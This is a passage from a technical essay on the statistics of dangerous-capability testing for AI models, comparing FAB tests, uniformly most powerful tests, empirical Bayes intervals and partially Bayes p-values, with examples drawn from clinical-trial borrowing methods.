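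If the dangerous rate is 30% instead, each additional success multiplies the ratio by about 3.9. The ratio still ranks the outcomes in the same order, and the cutoff depends only on their probabilities at 10%, so the test is the same. It is the best test against every rate above 10%, which makes it uniformly most powerful. The Karlin–Rubin theorem guarantees that such a test exists whenever, for every pair of rates, the ratio moves in only one direction as the data increase. This holds for success counts and for a normal estimate with a known standard error. In the normal case, the ratio for a true value θ standard errors above the threshold is exp(θz − θ²/2), which rises with z for every positive θ.

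Hoff's method picks the 5% test with the highest average power over the prior. If the prior covers only dangerous rates, this is the ordinary one-sided test, because a test that is best at every dangerous rate is also best on any average of them. In the two-sided problem, the likelihood ratio rises with z for positive θ and falls for negative θ. No test is best in both directions, so the test the method picks depends on the prior.

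Because successes come in whole numbers, the theorem's exact 5% test must always flag a model with eight or more successes and flag one with seven at random, 14% of the time. Nobody would run a safety test that way, but no test with a 5% false-alarm rate can have more power. If a model's true success rate is 20%, a test of 40 attempts can therefore flag it at most 58% of the time, however much data the developer has on related models. Flagging only models with eight or more successes, without the random step, catches it 56% of the time.

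Varying the strictness of the test according to the relatives' results lowers average power. Suppose the developer tests at the 8% level when the relatives look dangerous and at the 2% level when they look safe. If both cases are equally common, the false-alarm rate is still 5% on average. But for a model two standard errors above the threshold, power is 72% at the 8% level and 48% at the 2% level, an average of 60%. Testing at 5% every time gives 64%. Each increase in the false-alarm rate adds less power than the one before, so mixing strict and lenient tests always loses some power. This argument depends on the relatives' results being independent of the direct data, and on the false-alarm limit holding whatever the relatives' true rates are. The FAB guarantee has the same two features.

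### The clinical-trial version

Medical statisticians also found that pooling adds no power to a single one-sided test while looking for ways to run very small trials. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, began with a trial of a targeted cancer drug in adults. Too few children had the same type of tumour for a separate trial, so the plan was to add a group of children and borrow from the adults' results. Many statisticians had proposed methods that borrow a lot when the two groups agree and little when they conflict. It seemed plausible that these methods could raise power when the groups agreed and still control false alarms when they conflicted.

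The adult results are already known when the children's trial begins, so any rule for combining the two only determines which outcomes of the children's trial count as success. The rule is therefore a test on the children's data alone, and it cannot be more powerful than the uniformly most powerful test with the same false-alarm rate.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give an example with 40 children and a null hypothesis that the response rate is at most 20%. They apply five methods of borrowing from the adult trial, in which 12 of 40 patients responded. The table gives the number of responding children each method requires to reject the null hypothesis at its usual cutoff, with the resulting false-alarm rate and the power if the true response rate is 30%.

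| Method | Responders needed | False-alarm rate | Power at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Adult data at half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Adult data weighted by similarity | 11 | 16% | 69% |
| Mixture of an adult-based and a vague prior | 11 | 16% | 69% |
| Hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Pool unless a test finds a difference | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Each of the five borrowing methods gains power by requiring fewer responders for a positive result. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues tightened the cutoffs to bring the false-alarm rate back under 5%, all five required 13 responders, the same number as the test without borrowing.

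Borrowing can also reduce power. One deliberately extreme method uses the adult data only if the response rates in children and adults match exactly. With 30 responders among 100 adults, the rates match when 12 children respond. After correction for false alarms, the method declares success if 12 children respond or if 16 or more do, but not if 13, 14 or 15 do. Its power at a true rate of 30% is about 25%, compared with 42% for the ordinary test. Less artificial methods can have the same defect.

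*Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to check claims about power. The analyst calculates the borrowing method's false-alarm rate, sets the ordinary test to the same rate, and compares their power. The paper applies this to a trial with 25 observations that borrows from 20 external ones at half weight, with an intended false-alarm rate of 2.5%. When the external data came from a population with a real effect, the actual rate averaged 12.1% across 100 simulated data sets, ranging from 0.7% to 41.9%. Power also rose, but the ordinary test at the same false-alarm rate matched it every time. With an adaptive weight and 1,000 external observations, some external results produced another split rule like the one with 12 and 16 responders, and borrowing lost power.

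The same check is useful for any pooled dangerous-capability test. If a developer reports that pooling caught more dangerous models, readers can compare the pooled test with an ordinary test that has the same false-alarm rate, which might have caught just as many.

### Using a two-sided FAB test for danger flags anyway

Suppose a developer uses the two-sided FAB test anyway, and flags the model only when the result is significant and the score is above the threshold. The threshold score is 10%, the standard error is 6 points, and the model's true score is 22%, two standard errors above the threshold. All the tests in the table have a nominal level of 5%.

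| Test | Flag if Z is above | False alarms at the threshold | Power at a true score of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, no borrowing | 1.645 | 5.0% | 64% |
| FAB, siblings average 13% (b = 1) | 1.68 | 4.6% | 62% |
| Two-sided, no borrowing | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| FAB, siblings average 7% (b = −1) | 2.68 | 0.4% | 25% |
| FAB, siblings average 8% and vary little (b = −2.67) | 4.31 | under 0.001% | 1% |

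The FAB test with b = 1 has 62% power, compared with 52% for the two-sided test and 64% for the ordinary one-sided test, which does not use the siblings' results. Hoff proves that the FAB p-value approaches the one-sided p-value as b grows. For any result above the threshold, the FAB p-value is larger than the one-sided p-value whatever the value of b. A pool of dangerous siblings can therefore bring the power of the two-sided test up to, but not above, that of the one-sided test.

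A pool of safe relatives makes a dangerous exception much harder to catch. With b = −1, the model must score 26% instead of 20% to be flagged, and power falls from 64% to 25%. To get back to 64%, the developer would need almost twice as many attempts. The last row uses the prior from the earlier outlier example, where the outlier's true score was 30%. The FAB test caught that outlier only 16% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary one-sided test.

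The false-alarm column explains the difference. A FAB test whose low-side results go unused is a one-sided test at a stricter level, 0.4% for b = −1. The developer asked for a 5% test but got a 0.4% test because the siblings were safe. Moving the cutoff back to give the high side its full 5% returns it to 1.645, and the siblings no longer affect the test.

The FAB test of whether this model is above the threshold on this task is valid, but it has less power than the textbook test at every dangerous rate.

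### Where borrowed information still adds power

The Karlin–Rubin argument requires one quantity and one direction of interest. With several quantities or both directions, no test is most powerful against every alternative, and a prior can help.

Two-sided questions are the simplest case. For example, a developer might ask whether compressing a model changed its performance in either direction. If related models suggest a small rise, the FAB test has more power than the ordinary test to detect a rise and less to detect a fall. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues extend their result to many two-sided tests, provided the test is unbiased, meaning that it rejects a false null hypothesis at least as often as a true one. The FAB test gets its extra power by violating this condition. With b = 1, it rejects 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, but only 2.9% of the time when the true value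 is half a standard error below the null value. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues think a test should be unbiased in practice, but an analyst with good grounds to expect a rise could reasonably disagree.

The possible gains are larger when the hypothesis covers several tasks at once. McCormack and Hoff compare the F-test, which is equally sensitive in all directions, with the extreme version of their test, the cone test, which rejects when the angle between the data and one expected direction is small enough. If the number of coefficients grows in proportion to the number of observations while the total effect stays fixed, the F-test's power falls to its false-alarm rate, but the cone test keeps some power if the expected direction is right.

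Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, the errors are independent with known standard errors, and its true score on each task is one standard error above the null value. The F-test then becomes a chi-squared test, which adds up the squares of the ten Z-values and has about 54% power. A test that adds up the Z-values themselves, because the analyst expects all ten to be high, has 94% power. But if five of the true scores are one standard error above the null value and five are one below, the departures cancel in the sum, and that test's power drops to 5%, while the chi-squared test still has about 54%. McCormack and Hoff do not recommend the cone test on its own, because nobody knows the right direction exactly. Their full test lies between the two, and moves towards the F-test when the other groups provide only weak information.

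This kind of borrowing can also help with danger flags if the question is whether a model exceeds the threshold on any of the ten tasks. The developer can use the siblings' results to give each task a weight of zero or more, then add up the weighted Z-values. If all ten true scores are at or below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any such weights, as long as they are independent of the model's own results. Suppose the model is two standard errors above the threshold on three tasks and exactly at it on the other seven. Equal weights give 60% power. If the siblings' results correctly point to those three tasks, putting all the weight on them raises power to 97%. If the results point to three of the other seven and those get all the weight, power is 5%. A flag from this test doesn't show which task is responsible, so the developer would need to follow it up.

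Decisions about many models are similar in structure to basket trials, which give one drug to several groups of patients. Sauer, Ritz and Kieser (2026) prove in *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* that in general no uniformly most powerful test exists for these trials. Their counterexample has two groups with normally distributed outcomes. The null hypothesis is that both groups are exactly at the threshold, and the alternative is that at least one is above it and neither is below.

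If only the first group is above the threshold, the best test uses only the first group's data. If both groups are above it by the same amount, the best test averages all the data. A uniformly most powerful test would have to be the best test in both cases. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best test against a specific alternative is essentially unique, and these two tests reject different sets of outcomes, so no uniformly most powerful test exists.

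With two AI models in place of the patient groups, equal standard errors and a 5% level, the figures are as follows.

| Truth | Power of the test on model 1 alone | Power of the test on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Only model 1 is two standard errors above the threshold | 64% | 41% |
| Both models are two standard errors above the threshold | 64% | 88% |

The gain to 88% is real, but it applies to a different claim, that at least one model is above the threshold. The averaging test doesn't show which one. If model 2 is dangerous and model 1 is exactly at the threshold, the test rejects 41% of the time, and a developer who treated each rejection as a flag on model 1 would have that false-alarm rate for model 1. Partly for this reason, and partly because of their comparison study, Sauer and colleagues advise against borrowing when each group needs its own strict control of false alarms.

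Pooling can add power if the developer limits only the total number of false alarms over a set of models. The developer can then test suspicious models at a higher significance level and the others at a lower one, which increases power if the dangerous models are among the suspicious ones.

### Accepting more false alarms on purpose

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues still see value in borrowing, but they think the strict limit on false alarms must be dropped if the external data are worth using. The trial will take place in one actual state of the world, and borrowing makes a wrong decision less likely if the external data describe that state well. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration acknowledged in 2018 that conventional error control "generally limits or completely eliminates the benefits of borrowing", and that it left sponsors room to discuss such designs.

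Some researchers have accepted this openly. *Bayesian methods* describes an analysis of the sepsis trial TIGRIS with a prior built from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES. If the treatment has no effect, the analysis has more than a 5% chance of concluding that it works. The researchers considered requiring 99% certainty of benefit instead of 95%, but this would cancel the gain in power. In their view, anyone who insists on strict control of false alarms has no reason to use the favourable prior.

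One argument for a higher false-alarm rate is about costs. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2026), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, point out that a test's level can stand for the relative cost of the two errors. An analyst who wants to minimise the expected cost rejects the null hypothesis when its probability is below

cost of a miss / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm).

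With normal data and no prior information, the probability of the null hypothesis equals the one-sided p-value. Testing at the 5% level therefore means treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. That may suit a drug regulator, but it is odd for a developer looking for dangerous capabilities. If the two errors were equally bad, the developer would test at the 50% level and flag every model that scored above the threshold.

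This is a good argument for a higher level, but the developer can raise the level without pooling. An ordinary test at the 10% level has 76% power against a model two standard errors above the threshold. Pooling instead raises the level for models with dangerous relatives and lowers it for models with safe ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer trusts the relatives as evidence about the model being tested.

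A second argument is that the worst case may be very unlikely. It matters most in trials that compare a treated group with a control group and add control data from an earlier study. Studies of how much an AI model helps novices could also borrow control participants. If the new control group differs from the old one, a fixed amount of borrowing can push the false-alarm rate towards 100%. If the two are similar, borrowing can raise power without raising false alarms. Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, calls the range of control means where this happens the "sweet spot", but nobody can be sure of being in it because the true control mean is unknown. In an example with adaptive borrowing, the false-alarm rate rises to 4.7% at worst, from an intended 2.5%. The ordinary test has 78% power at a 2.5% false-alarm rate and 86% at 4.7%, and in designs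 like this one borrowing typically has slightly less power than an ordinary test set to the same worst-case rate. Gains are possible only if the analyst assumes that the two control groups are similar, or averages the error rates over a prior. Calderazzo and colleagues find that when the prior is correct, full borrowing keeps the average false-alarm rate at 2.5% and has higher average power. Unlike the FAB guarantee, this one depends on the prior.

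Calderazzo and colleagues propose a compromise with limits set in advance. For each possible result in the control group, they work out the significance level at which the ordinary test would lead to the same decision as full borrowing. If that level is above an upper limit or below a lower one, they use the limit instead. In their simulations, the usual level is 2.5% and the limits are 7.5% and 1%. The upper limit caps the false-alarm rate even if the external data are badly misleading, and the lower limit caps the loss of power.

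For danger flags, a developer could keep the test's significance level between the usual 5% and, say, 10%. Suspicious results from related models would then make a flag easier to raise, but safe results could never make the test stricter than the ordinary 5% test. With independent direct data, the false-alarm rate for each model would be at most 10%, however wrong the pooling model was. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, an ordinary 10% test would have at least as much power against every dangerous rate. The reason to prefer the compromise would be fewer false alarms on models whose relatives are safe.

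## Methods that lose their guarantee when the pooling model is wrong

In a FAB test, the siblings' results help to choose the test, but the cutoff comes from the distribution of the direct data under the null hypothesis. Many pooling methods have no such cutoff. They base the decision on the siblings' results and the direct data combined, so an error in the pooling model carries over into the decision. The harm depends largely on whether the analyst pools the true scores or only the noise in the measurements.

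### Flagging on a posterior probability

The most direct method uses a hierarchical model, a pooling model that treats each true score as a draw from a common distribution. The analyst updates that distribution with the direct data to get a posterior distribution, which describes what to believe about the score if the pooling model is right. The developer flags the AI model if the posterior probability that its true score exceeds the threshold is above 95%.

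Let θ again be the distance of the true score from the threshold, with a direct estimate Y, a standard error σ, and a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The posterior is then normal. Its mean is the pooled estimate wY + (1 − w)μ, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and its variance is wσ². In terms of Z = Y/σ, the posterior probability is above 95% when

Z > 1.645 · √(1 + σ²/τ²) − μσ/τ².

The last term is b/2, the same shift as in the FAB test. The FAB cutoff moves with b to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. Here nothing compensates for the shift, so the false-alarm rate depends on the siblings' average.

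If the threshold is 10% and σ and τ are both 6 points, the cutoff for Z is 2.33 minus the prior mean, measured in standard errors.

| Siblings' average | Prior mean, in standard errors from the threshold | Flag if Z is above | False alarms at a true score of 10% | Power at a true score of 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −1 | 3.33 | 0.04% | 9% |
| 10% | 0 | 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 16% | 1 | 1.33 | 9% | 75% |
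| 22% | 2 | 0.33 | 37% | 95% |

A model whose siblings average 22% is flagged if it scores at least 12%, while one whose siblings average 4% must score at least 30%. The same harmless model could have a false-alarm rate of 0.0004 or 0.37, depending on its siblings' average score. As in the children's cancer trial, the higher power in the lower rows comes entirely from the lower cutoff.

More attempts lower the false-alarm rate only slowly. In the last row, it falls from 37% to 20% with four times as many attempts, and is still 12% with sixteen times as many.

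Few of the method's flags are false if the family's true scores are normally distributed around 22% with a standard deviation of 6 points. Only 2.3% of models are then harmless, with true scores at or below 10%. The rule flags about a quarter of these, but they make up less than 1% of all its flags. This guarantee limits the share of false flags across a population of models, but it doesn't limit the false-alarm rate for a particular harmless model.

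It also depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose a fifth of the models have true scores of 10% and the rest have true scores of 25%. The mean is still 22% and the standard deviation is still 6 points, so the normal prior is wrong only about the shape. About 9% of the flags are now false, although each flag has a posterior probability below 5% of being false under the normal prior.

Basket trials have the same problem. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) explains that hierarchical models are likely to produce too many false alarms when the patient groups differ, because the posterior probabilities move towards the common mean. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (2022) examines a four-group design based on one that was tuned to give few false alarms when the drug works in no group. If the drug works in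 one group, that group's results can pull the estimates for the other three across the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is high. Similarly, calibrating a pooled test on a family of harmless models would not control false alarms for the harmless models when another model in the family is dangerous.

Pooling can also lower the false-alarm rate. In the simulations in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025), which covered both side effects and benefits, analysing each group separately gave the highest false-alarm rates. This agrees with the second row of the table, where siblings at the threshold bring the rate down to 1%. But the rates for the borrowing methods varied considerably when the groups were similar in only one of the two outcomes. A developer who wants a 5% test needs to know the rate in advance, and with a posterior-probability rule the rate depends on how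 similar the siblings are to the tested model, which the developer is unsure about.

### Why intervals can be right on average and wrong for the outlier

Empirical Bayes intervals also lose their guarantee when the pooling model is wrong. The usual 95% interval is the pooled estimate plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations. When σ and τ are equal, it is 71% as wide as the ordinary interval, so it appeals to anyone with few measurements.

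Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, explains what its 95% refers to. If the prior is correct, the interval contains 95% of the posterior distribution for every possible result. Averaging over all results and all true values therefore also gives 95%:

∫ P(interval contains θ | θ) g(θ) dθ = 0.95,

where g is the density of the true values. The equation fixes only the average of the coverage rates. Every interval has the same width, but the pooled estimate is biased towards the family's mean, and the bias grows with the distance from it. Models near the mean therefore have coverage above 95%, and models far from it have coverage that can approach zero. Yu and Hoff describe the same pattern.

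Hoff points out that the outliers are often the cases people care about most, such as counties with high levels of radioactive radon gas or students who struggle with tests. For a developer, the outlier might be the one dangerous model in an otherwise safe family.

Adding more siblings does not solve this. Hoff compares an insurer with a school. The insurer charges the same premium to everyone who made two claims last year, so it needs that group's average future claims, which it can estimate as precisely as it likes with enough customers. The school wants to know one student's ability. Data on a million other students would reveal the average ability of everyone who got 12 out of 20 questions right, but this student could be well above or below that average. The school could find out only by asking this student more questions.

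The usual interval also ignores the uncertainty in the estimated prior. Carl Morris proposed widening the interval to allow for it, and Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed a correction based on simulated data sets. These corrections are meant to restore the average coverage rate, so coverage for an outlier can still be very poor.

### Intervals that survive a wrong shape

*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval can be as low as 74% if the true values do not follow a normal distribution.

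The 74% follows from Chebyshev's inequality. When the direct data are very noisy compared with the differences between models, the pooled estimate is practically the family's mean, and the interval is roughly μ ± 1.96τ. Chebyshev's inequality says that, for any distribution, at most 1/1.96² ≈ 26% of values can lie 1.96 or more standard deviations from the mean. A distribution with 74% of the models at the mean and 13% just beyond each end of the interval can come arbitrarily close to this limit. With less shrinkage, worst-case coverage is higher. Armstrong and colleagues' rule of thumb is that coverage falls short by less than 5 percentage points if the direct estimate has a weight w of at least 0.3. In the first shrinkage example, the weight was 0.2.

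Their remedy keeps the pooled estimate but widens the interval enough for the worst possible shape. For a model whose true value is θ, the pooled estimate has standard deviation wσ, and its bias in units of that standard deviation is

d = σ(μ − θ)/τ².

An interval that extends χ of these units in each direction misses the true value with probability

r(d, χ) = Φ(−χ − d) + Φ(−χ + d).

The analyst doesn't know d for an individual model but can estimate the average of d² over all the models, which is σ²/τ². Among all distributions of d with that average d², Armstrong and colleagues find the one that makes the intervals miss most often, and choose χ so that even then they miss only 5% of the time on average.

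When σ and τ are equal, χ is about 3.26 and the interval is 83% as wide as the ordinary one. In the worst case, about 93% of the models are at the family's mean and 7% are 3.7 standard deviations away. The interval almost never misses the true value for models in the first group, but misses it about two times in three for those in the second. Coverage with equal σ and τ is as follows.

| Distance of the true score from the family's mean | Empirical Bayes interval | Robust interval | Ordinary interval |
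|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 99% | over 99% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | 11% | 23% | 95% |

If the family averages 28% and one model's true score is exactly 10%, that model is three standard deviations below the mean. The robust interval for this model then lies entirely above 10% about 40% of the time, and each time a developer who used the interval to raise flags would raise a false alarm.

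The recommended version of the interval also uses the kurtosis of the true values, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are. This makes the interval shorter when extreme outliers are rare. If the true values are normal and w is at least 0.1, protecting against a wrong distribution shape makes the interval at most 11.4% longer than the usual empirical Bayes interval.

The guarantee requires the direct estimates to be approximately normal, with reliable standard errors. It also requires enough cases to estimate the mean, variance and kurtosis of the true values well, and the proof covers only the limit as the number of cases grows. The cases need not be independent as long as these estimates converge on the right values. If the analyst predicts each true value from known characteristics, the standard version also assumes that the spread around the prediction doesn't depend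 on those characteristics or on the standard error. This assumption could fail for AI tests if models vary more on long tasks, which also tend to have fewer attempts. Armstrong and colleagues offer a version that estimates the spread separately for different kinds of cases.

They defend the average guarantee on three grounds. First, an analyst who reports shrunken estimates has already accepted larger errors for some cases in return for smaller errors overall, and it is consistent to treat uncertainty the same way. Second, when there are many cases and they don't depend on each other too strongly, about 95% or more of the intervals will contain their true values. Third, intervals that guarantee coverage for every case can't be made much narrower than the ordinary ones. Pratt showed that no interval with 95% coverage for each case can have an expected width more than 15% below that of the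 ordinary interval, even if the analyst designs it around the true value.

This trade-off is sensible for an economist comparing hundreds of neighbourhoods but poor for a developer who may have to halt work on a single model, since the misses fall mainly on the models that least resemble the related models they are pooled with. The analyst can protect a recognisable group by including group membership among the characteristics used to predict the true values. For example, if the prediction uses a model's generation, average coverage holds within each generation. This does not protect an outlier that nobody has a reason to single out.

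Average coverage also fails if the developer looks only at the intervals for the highest scores, as it does for ordinary confidence intervals. Armstrong and colleagues derive a wider interval that restores 95% average coverage among cases whose direct estimates fall in a chosen range. Their method also works for non-normal data if the analyst can calculate how often an interval would miss each possible true value. They construct such an interval for Poisson counts.

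### Pooling only the noise

An analyst can also borrow information about how noisy the measurements are without borrowing any about the scores. Suppose a developer measures a model's score five times. The score is the primary parameter, the one the developer wants to know. The variance of the measurements is a nuisance parameter, which the developer needs only for the calculation. Five measurements give a poor estimate of the variance, so the t-test needs high cutoffs.

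In 1975 the statistician David Cox called an analysis partially Bayes if it uses a prior for the nuisance parameters and treats the primary parameters as fixed and unknown. A widely used example is limma, a software package that Gordon Smyth developed for experiments measuring thousands of genes in a few samples. The package's method assumes that the variances of different genes follow a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, and estimates from all the genes a typical variance s₀² and a number ν₀ that is large when the genes have similar variances. If one gene's own variance estimate is s², with ν degrees of freedom, the method replaces it with

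s̃² = (ν₀s₀² + νs²)/(ν₀ + ν).

The analyst divides the gene's estimated effect by s̃ and compares the result to a t distribution with ν₀ + ν degrees of freedom instead of ν. The analyst does not shrink the effect itself.

For an AI model measured five times, ν is 4. If ν₀ is also 4, s̃² is the plain average of the model's own variance, s², and the typical variance. When those two variances are equal and the estimate is 1.8 standard errors from the null value, limma lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.146 to 0.110. But the five measurements may happen to lie so close together that s² is a tenth of the typical variance. If the estimate is then 4 of the model's own standard errors from the null value, limma raises the p-value from 0.016 to 0.126, because it attributes most of the apparent precision to chance.

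Using the siblings only to estimate the noise is much safer than pooling scores, because high scores among the siblings then cannot make a harmless model look dangerous. The false-alarm rate can still be wrong for a model whose noise is unusual. In the extreme case, the siblings look so alike that the analyst uses one standard error for every model. A model whose true standard error is 50% larger then has a false-alarm rate of 19% in a two-sided 5% test.

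Ignatiadis and Sen (2023), in *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions*, drop limma's assumption about the shape of the distribution of variances. They estimate the whole distribution by maximum likelihood, using only the sample variances, and define the p-value as

p = E[2(1 − Φ(|Y|/σ)) | s²].

This is a weighted average of the p-values the analyst would get if σ were known. Each value of σ is weighted by how plausible it is, given the case's own sample variance and the estimated distribution. With limma's distribution, the formula gives limma's p-value exactly.

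The gain can be large. Ignatiadis and Sen reanalysed a comparison of two types of immune cell at 439,918 sites on the genome, with 4 degrees of freedom per site. Using a standard procedure to hold the false discovery rate at 5%, they found differences at one site with the t-test, 627 with limma and 969 with their own method. The one site found with the t-test had the second-smallest sample variance in the data set, and their method did not select it. Nobody knows which of the 969 differences are real, so the counts show greater power only if the error guarantee holds.

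The t-test's guarantee holds for any number of cases, whereas Ignatiadis and Sen's is asymptotic. They prove that, when the variances are random draws, the gap between a null p-value's distribution and the uniform one is at most a constant times (log n)^(5/2)/√n, where n is the number of cases. Without the constant, the bound is about 4.6 for 200 cases and 0.9 for 440,000. Since a gap between probabilities cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative with 200 cases unless the constant is very small. The actual error may be far smaller, but the proof does not establish that.

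The t-test guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only over all repetitions. Among those where the sample variance happens to be tiny, the rate can approach 100%. An analyst can't tell from a single case whether its variance is unusually small, but can use thousands of cases to see what is normal and correct for it.

### Three ways to judge a partially Bayes p-value

*Partially Bayes p-values for large scale inference* (Ignatiadis and Ma, 2025) extends the method to other nuisance parameters. The analyst summarises each case by a test statistic T and a second statistic U, whose distribution depends only on the nuisance parameter. The analyst then uses the U values from all the cases, together with a flexible prior, to infer which nuisance values are plausible for each case. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis and given all the U values, of a T at least as extreme as the one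 observed. Because the analyst does not use T to learn about the nuisance parameters, the same information is not used twice.

The nuisance parameter can be the shape of the noise. In one version, Ignatiadis and Ma assume that all cases share a symmetric but unknown noise distribution and learn it from the pooled data. Pooling is riskier when the nuisance parameter is a systematic bias. Ignatiadis and Ma reanalyse 38 experiments from the 1980s on the effect of magnetic fields on chicken brains, each with a sham run in which the field was off. Subtracting the sham result removes any bias that affects both runs but roughly doubles the variance. Their method instead uses all the sham runs to estimate how large such biases usually are, and adjusts for biases of that size. If that estimate were close to zero, the method would hardly adjust, and an experiment with a bias of two standard errors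 would give a false alarm about 52% of the time in a two-sided 5% test.

Whether a partially Bayes p-value is calibrated, meaning uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true, depends on what happens in the imagined repetitions. Ignatiadis and Ma distinguish three frames, all of which keep the primary parameters fixed:

- In the hierarchical Bayes frame, each repetition draws a new population distribution of nuisance parameters from the prior, then new nuisance parameters, then new data.
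- In the empirical Bayes frame, the population distribution stays the same, and each repetition draws new nuisance parameters and new data.
- In the frequentist frame, each case keeps its own nuisance parameter, and only the data change.

In the frequentist frame, the developer hypothetically repeats the tests on the same models with the same noise levels. In the empirical Bayes frame, the models also get new noise levels from the same population in each repetition. Calibration in the frequentist frame implies calibration in the empirical Bayes frame, which implies calibration in the hierarchical Bayes frame, but the reverse implications do not hold.

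In the hierarchical Bayes frame, the p-value is exactly uniform if the analyst's prior is the one that generated the data. Ignatiadis and Ma do not expect the prior to be correct in practice, so their main theorems concern the other two frames. These theorems are all asymptotic and require some regularity conditions.

Theorem 8 covers a fixed set of cases as the number of measurements of each grows. In the frequentist frame, the p-value for every true null hypothesis becomes uniform in this limit, provided that the posterior distribution for each case's nuisance parameter concentrates around the true value. This is the case-by-case validity a developer wants, but it holds only when each model has plenty of data of its own, which leaves little reason to borrow information from other models.

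Theorem 10 applies in the empirical Bayes setting, where the number of cases grows while the number of measurements per case stays fixed. Every null p-value again becomes uniform, provided that the estimated population distribution of nuisance parameters approaches the true one. But the false-alarm rate for a case is then an average over the nuisance values it might have drawn, so a model whose measurements are always noisy can still have a rate well above 5%.

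Theorem 13 takes the same growing number of cases to the frequentist frame, where such a model keeps its noise level in every repetition. The guarantee becomes weaker. In the limit,

(1/n) · Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α) ≤ α,

where the sum runs over the true null hypotheses and n is the number of all cases, true nulls or not. P-values with this property are called compound p-values. They limit the expected number of false alarms to αn, which is ten for 200 tests at the 5% level, but they allow the false alarms to be concentrated. If only 20 of the 200 null hypotheses are true, all ten expected false alarms could fall on those 20, which would give each of them a false-alarm rate of 50%.

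Ignatiadis and Ma intend their method for screening, and adopt the biostatistician Wolfgang Huber's distinction between "industrialist" and "craftsperson" p-values. The industrialist sifts thousands of hypotheses for follow-up experiments, as Ignatiadis and Ma do in their main example, a search for genes active in Crohn's disease. The craftsperson answers one question fixed in advance, and the p-value is the final result. A developer who uses flags only to decide which models to examine more closely is an industrialist, and may need only a limit on the total number of false alarms. A developer who halts the training of a particular model because of a flag needs a craftsperson's p-value.

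These theorems do not cover the success counts that many dangerous-capability tests produce, because Ignatiadis and Ma assume that the test statistic is continuous. They do not consider this assumption fundamental to the method, but their calibration results depend on it. For success counts from independent attempts with the same chance of success, there is also no separate noise level to learn from the siblings, because the variance of the observed rate depends only on the true rate and the number of attempts. The method suits continuous scores better, such as the average of several graded answers.

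The table lists what each method pools and what its guarantee requires. Every method also needs an accurate model of the direct data.

| Method | What the analyst pools | What must be true | Validity that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-probability flag | True scores | The prior matches the distribution of true scores, including its shape | At most 5% of flags are false, on average over the population |
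| Usual empirical Bayes interval | True scores | True scores are normally distributed, and there are enough cases to estimate the prior | 95% coverage on average over cases |
| Robust interval (Armstrong and colleagues) | Mean, variance and kurtosis of the true scores | There are enough cases to estimate these accurately | At least 95% coverage on average over cases, whatever the shape |
| limma p-value | Noise variances | Variances follow the assumed distribution, and there are many cases | Approximately valid for each case, averaged over the variances it might have drawn |
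| Ignatiadis and Sen's p-value | Noise variances | There are many cases, with variances in a bounded range | As for limma, without the assumed shape; on average over cases if the variances are fixed |
| Ignatiadis and Ma's p-value, many measurements per case | Nuisance parameters | The posterior finds each case's true nuisance value | Approximately valid for each case |
| Ignatiadis and Ma's p-value, many cases | Nuisance parameters | The estimated distribution of nuisance parameters approaches the true one | Approximately valid for each case if nuisance parameters are random draws; only on average over cases if they are fixed |

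## Shared tasks, small counts and other breaches of the proof's conditions

The FAB guarantee holds under a wrong pooling model only if the direct test is valid by itself and b, the number through which the prior enters the test, is independent of Z. AI evaluations can easily break both conditions. AISI describes typical evaluation data as nested, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subject areas, and often several models working on the same tasks.

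### Similar abilities and shared noise

Two models trained on much the same data may both have a true success rate of 30% on a task. Their scores will be similar, but this doesn't violate the proof's conditions. The proof treats true rates as fixed, so b only has to be independent of the luck in the tested model's own attempts. If every model makes its attempts separately, one model's lucky run has no effect on the others' scores.

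Shared noise is an error that affects several models' scores at once. If it raises the tested model's score, it also raises the siblings' average, so the prior tends to point in the same direction as the error. The siblings' results then look like independent support for the tested model's score, even though the same error has inflated both.

Indirect data can also match the new test poorly without sharing any noise with it. According to the online essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic averaged a science benchmark over 5 trials for some Claude models and 10 for others, and OpenAI cut the number of sampled answers on a mathematics benchmark from 64 to 8 between two models. Such changes make a prior based on earlier results less accurate, which reduces power. They don't make the prior depend on random variation in the new model's attempts, so the false-alarm rate does not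 change.

### The same tasks

Whether shared tasks create shared noise depends on what the developer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

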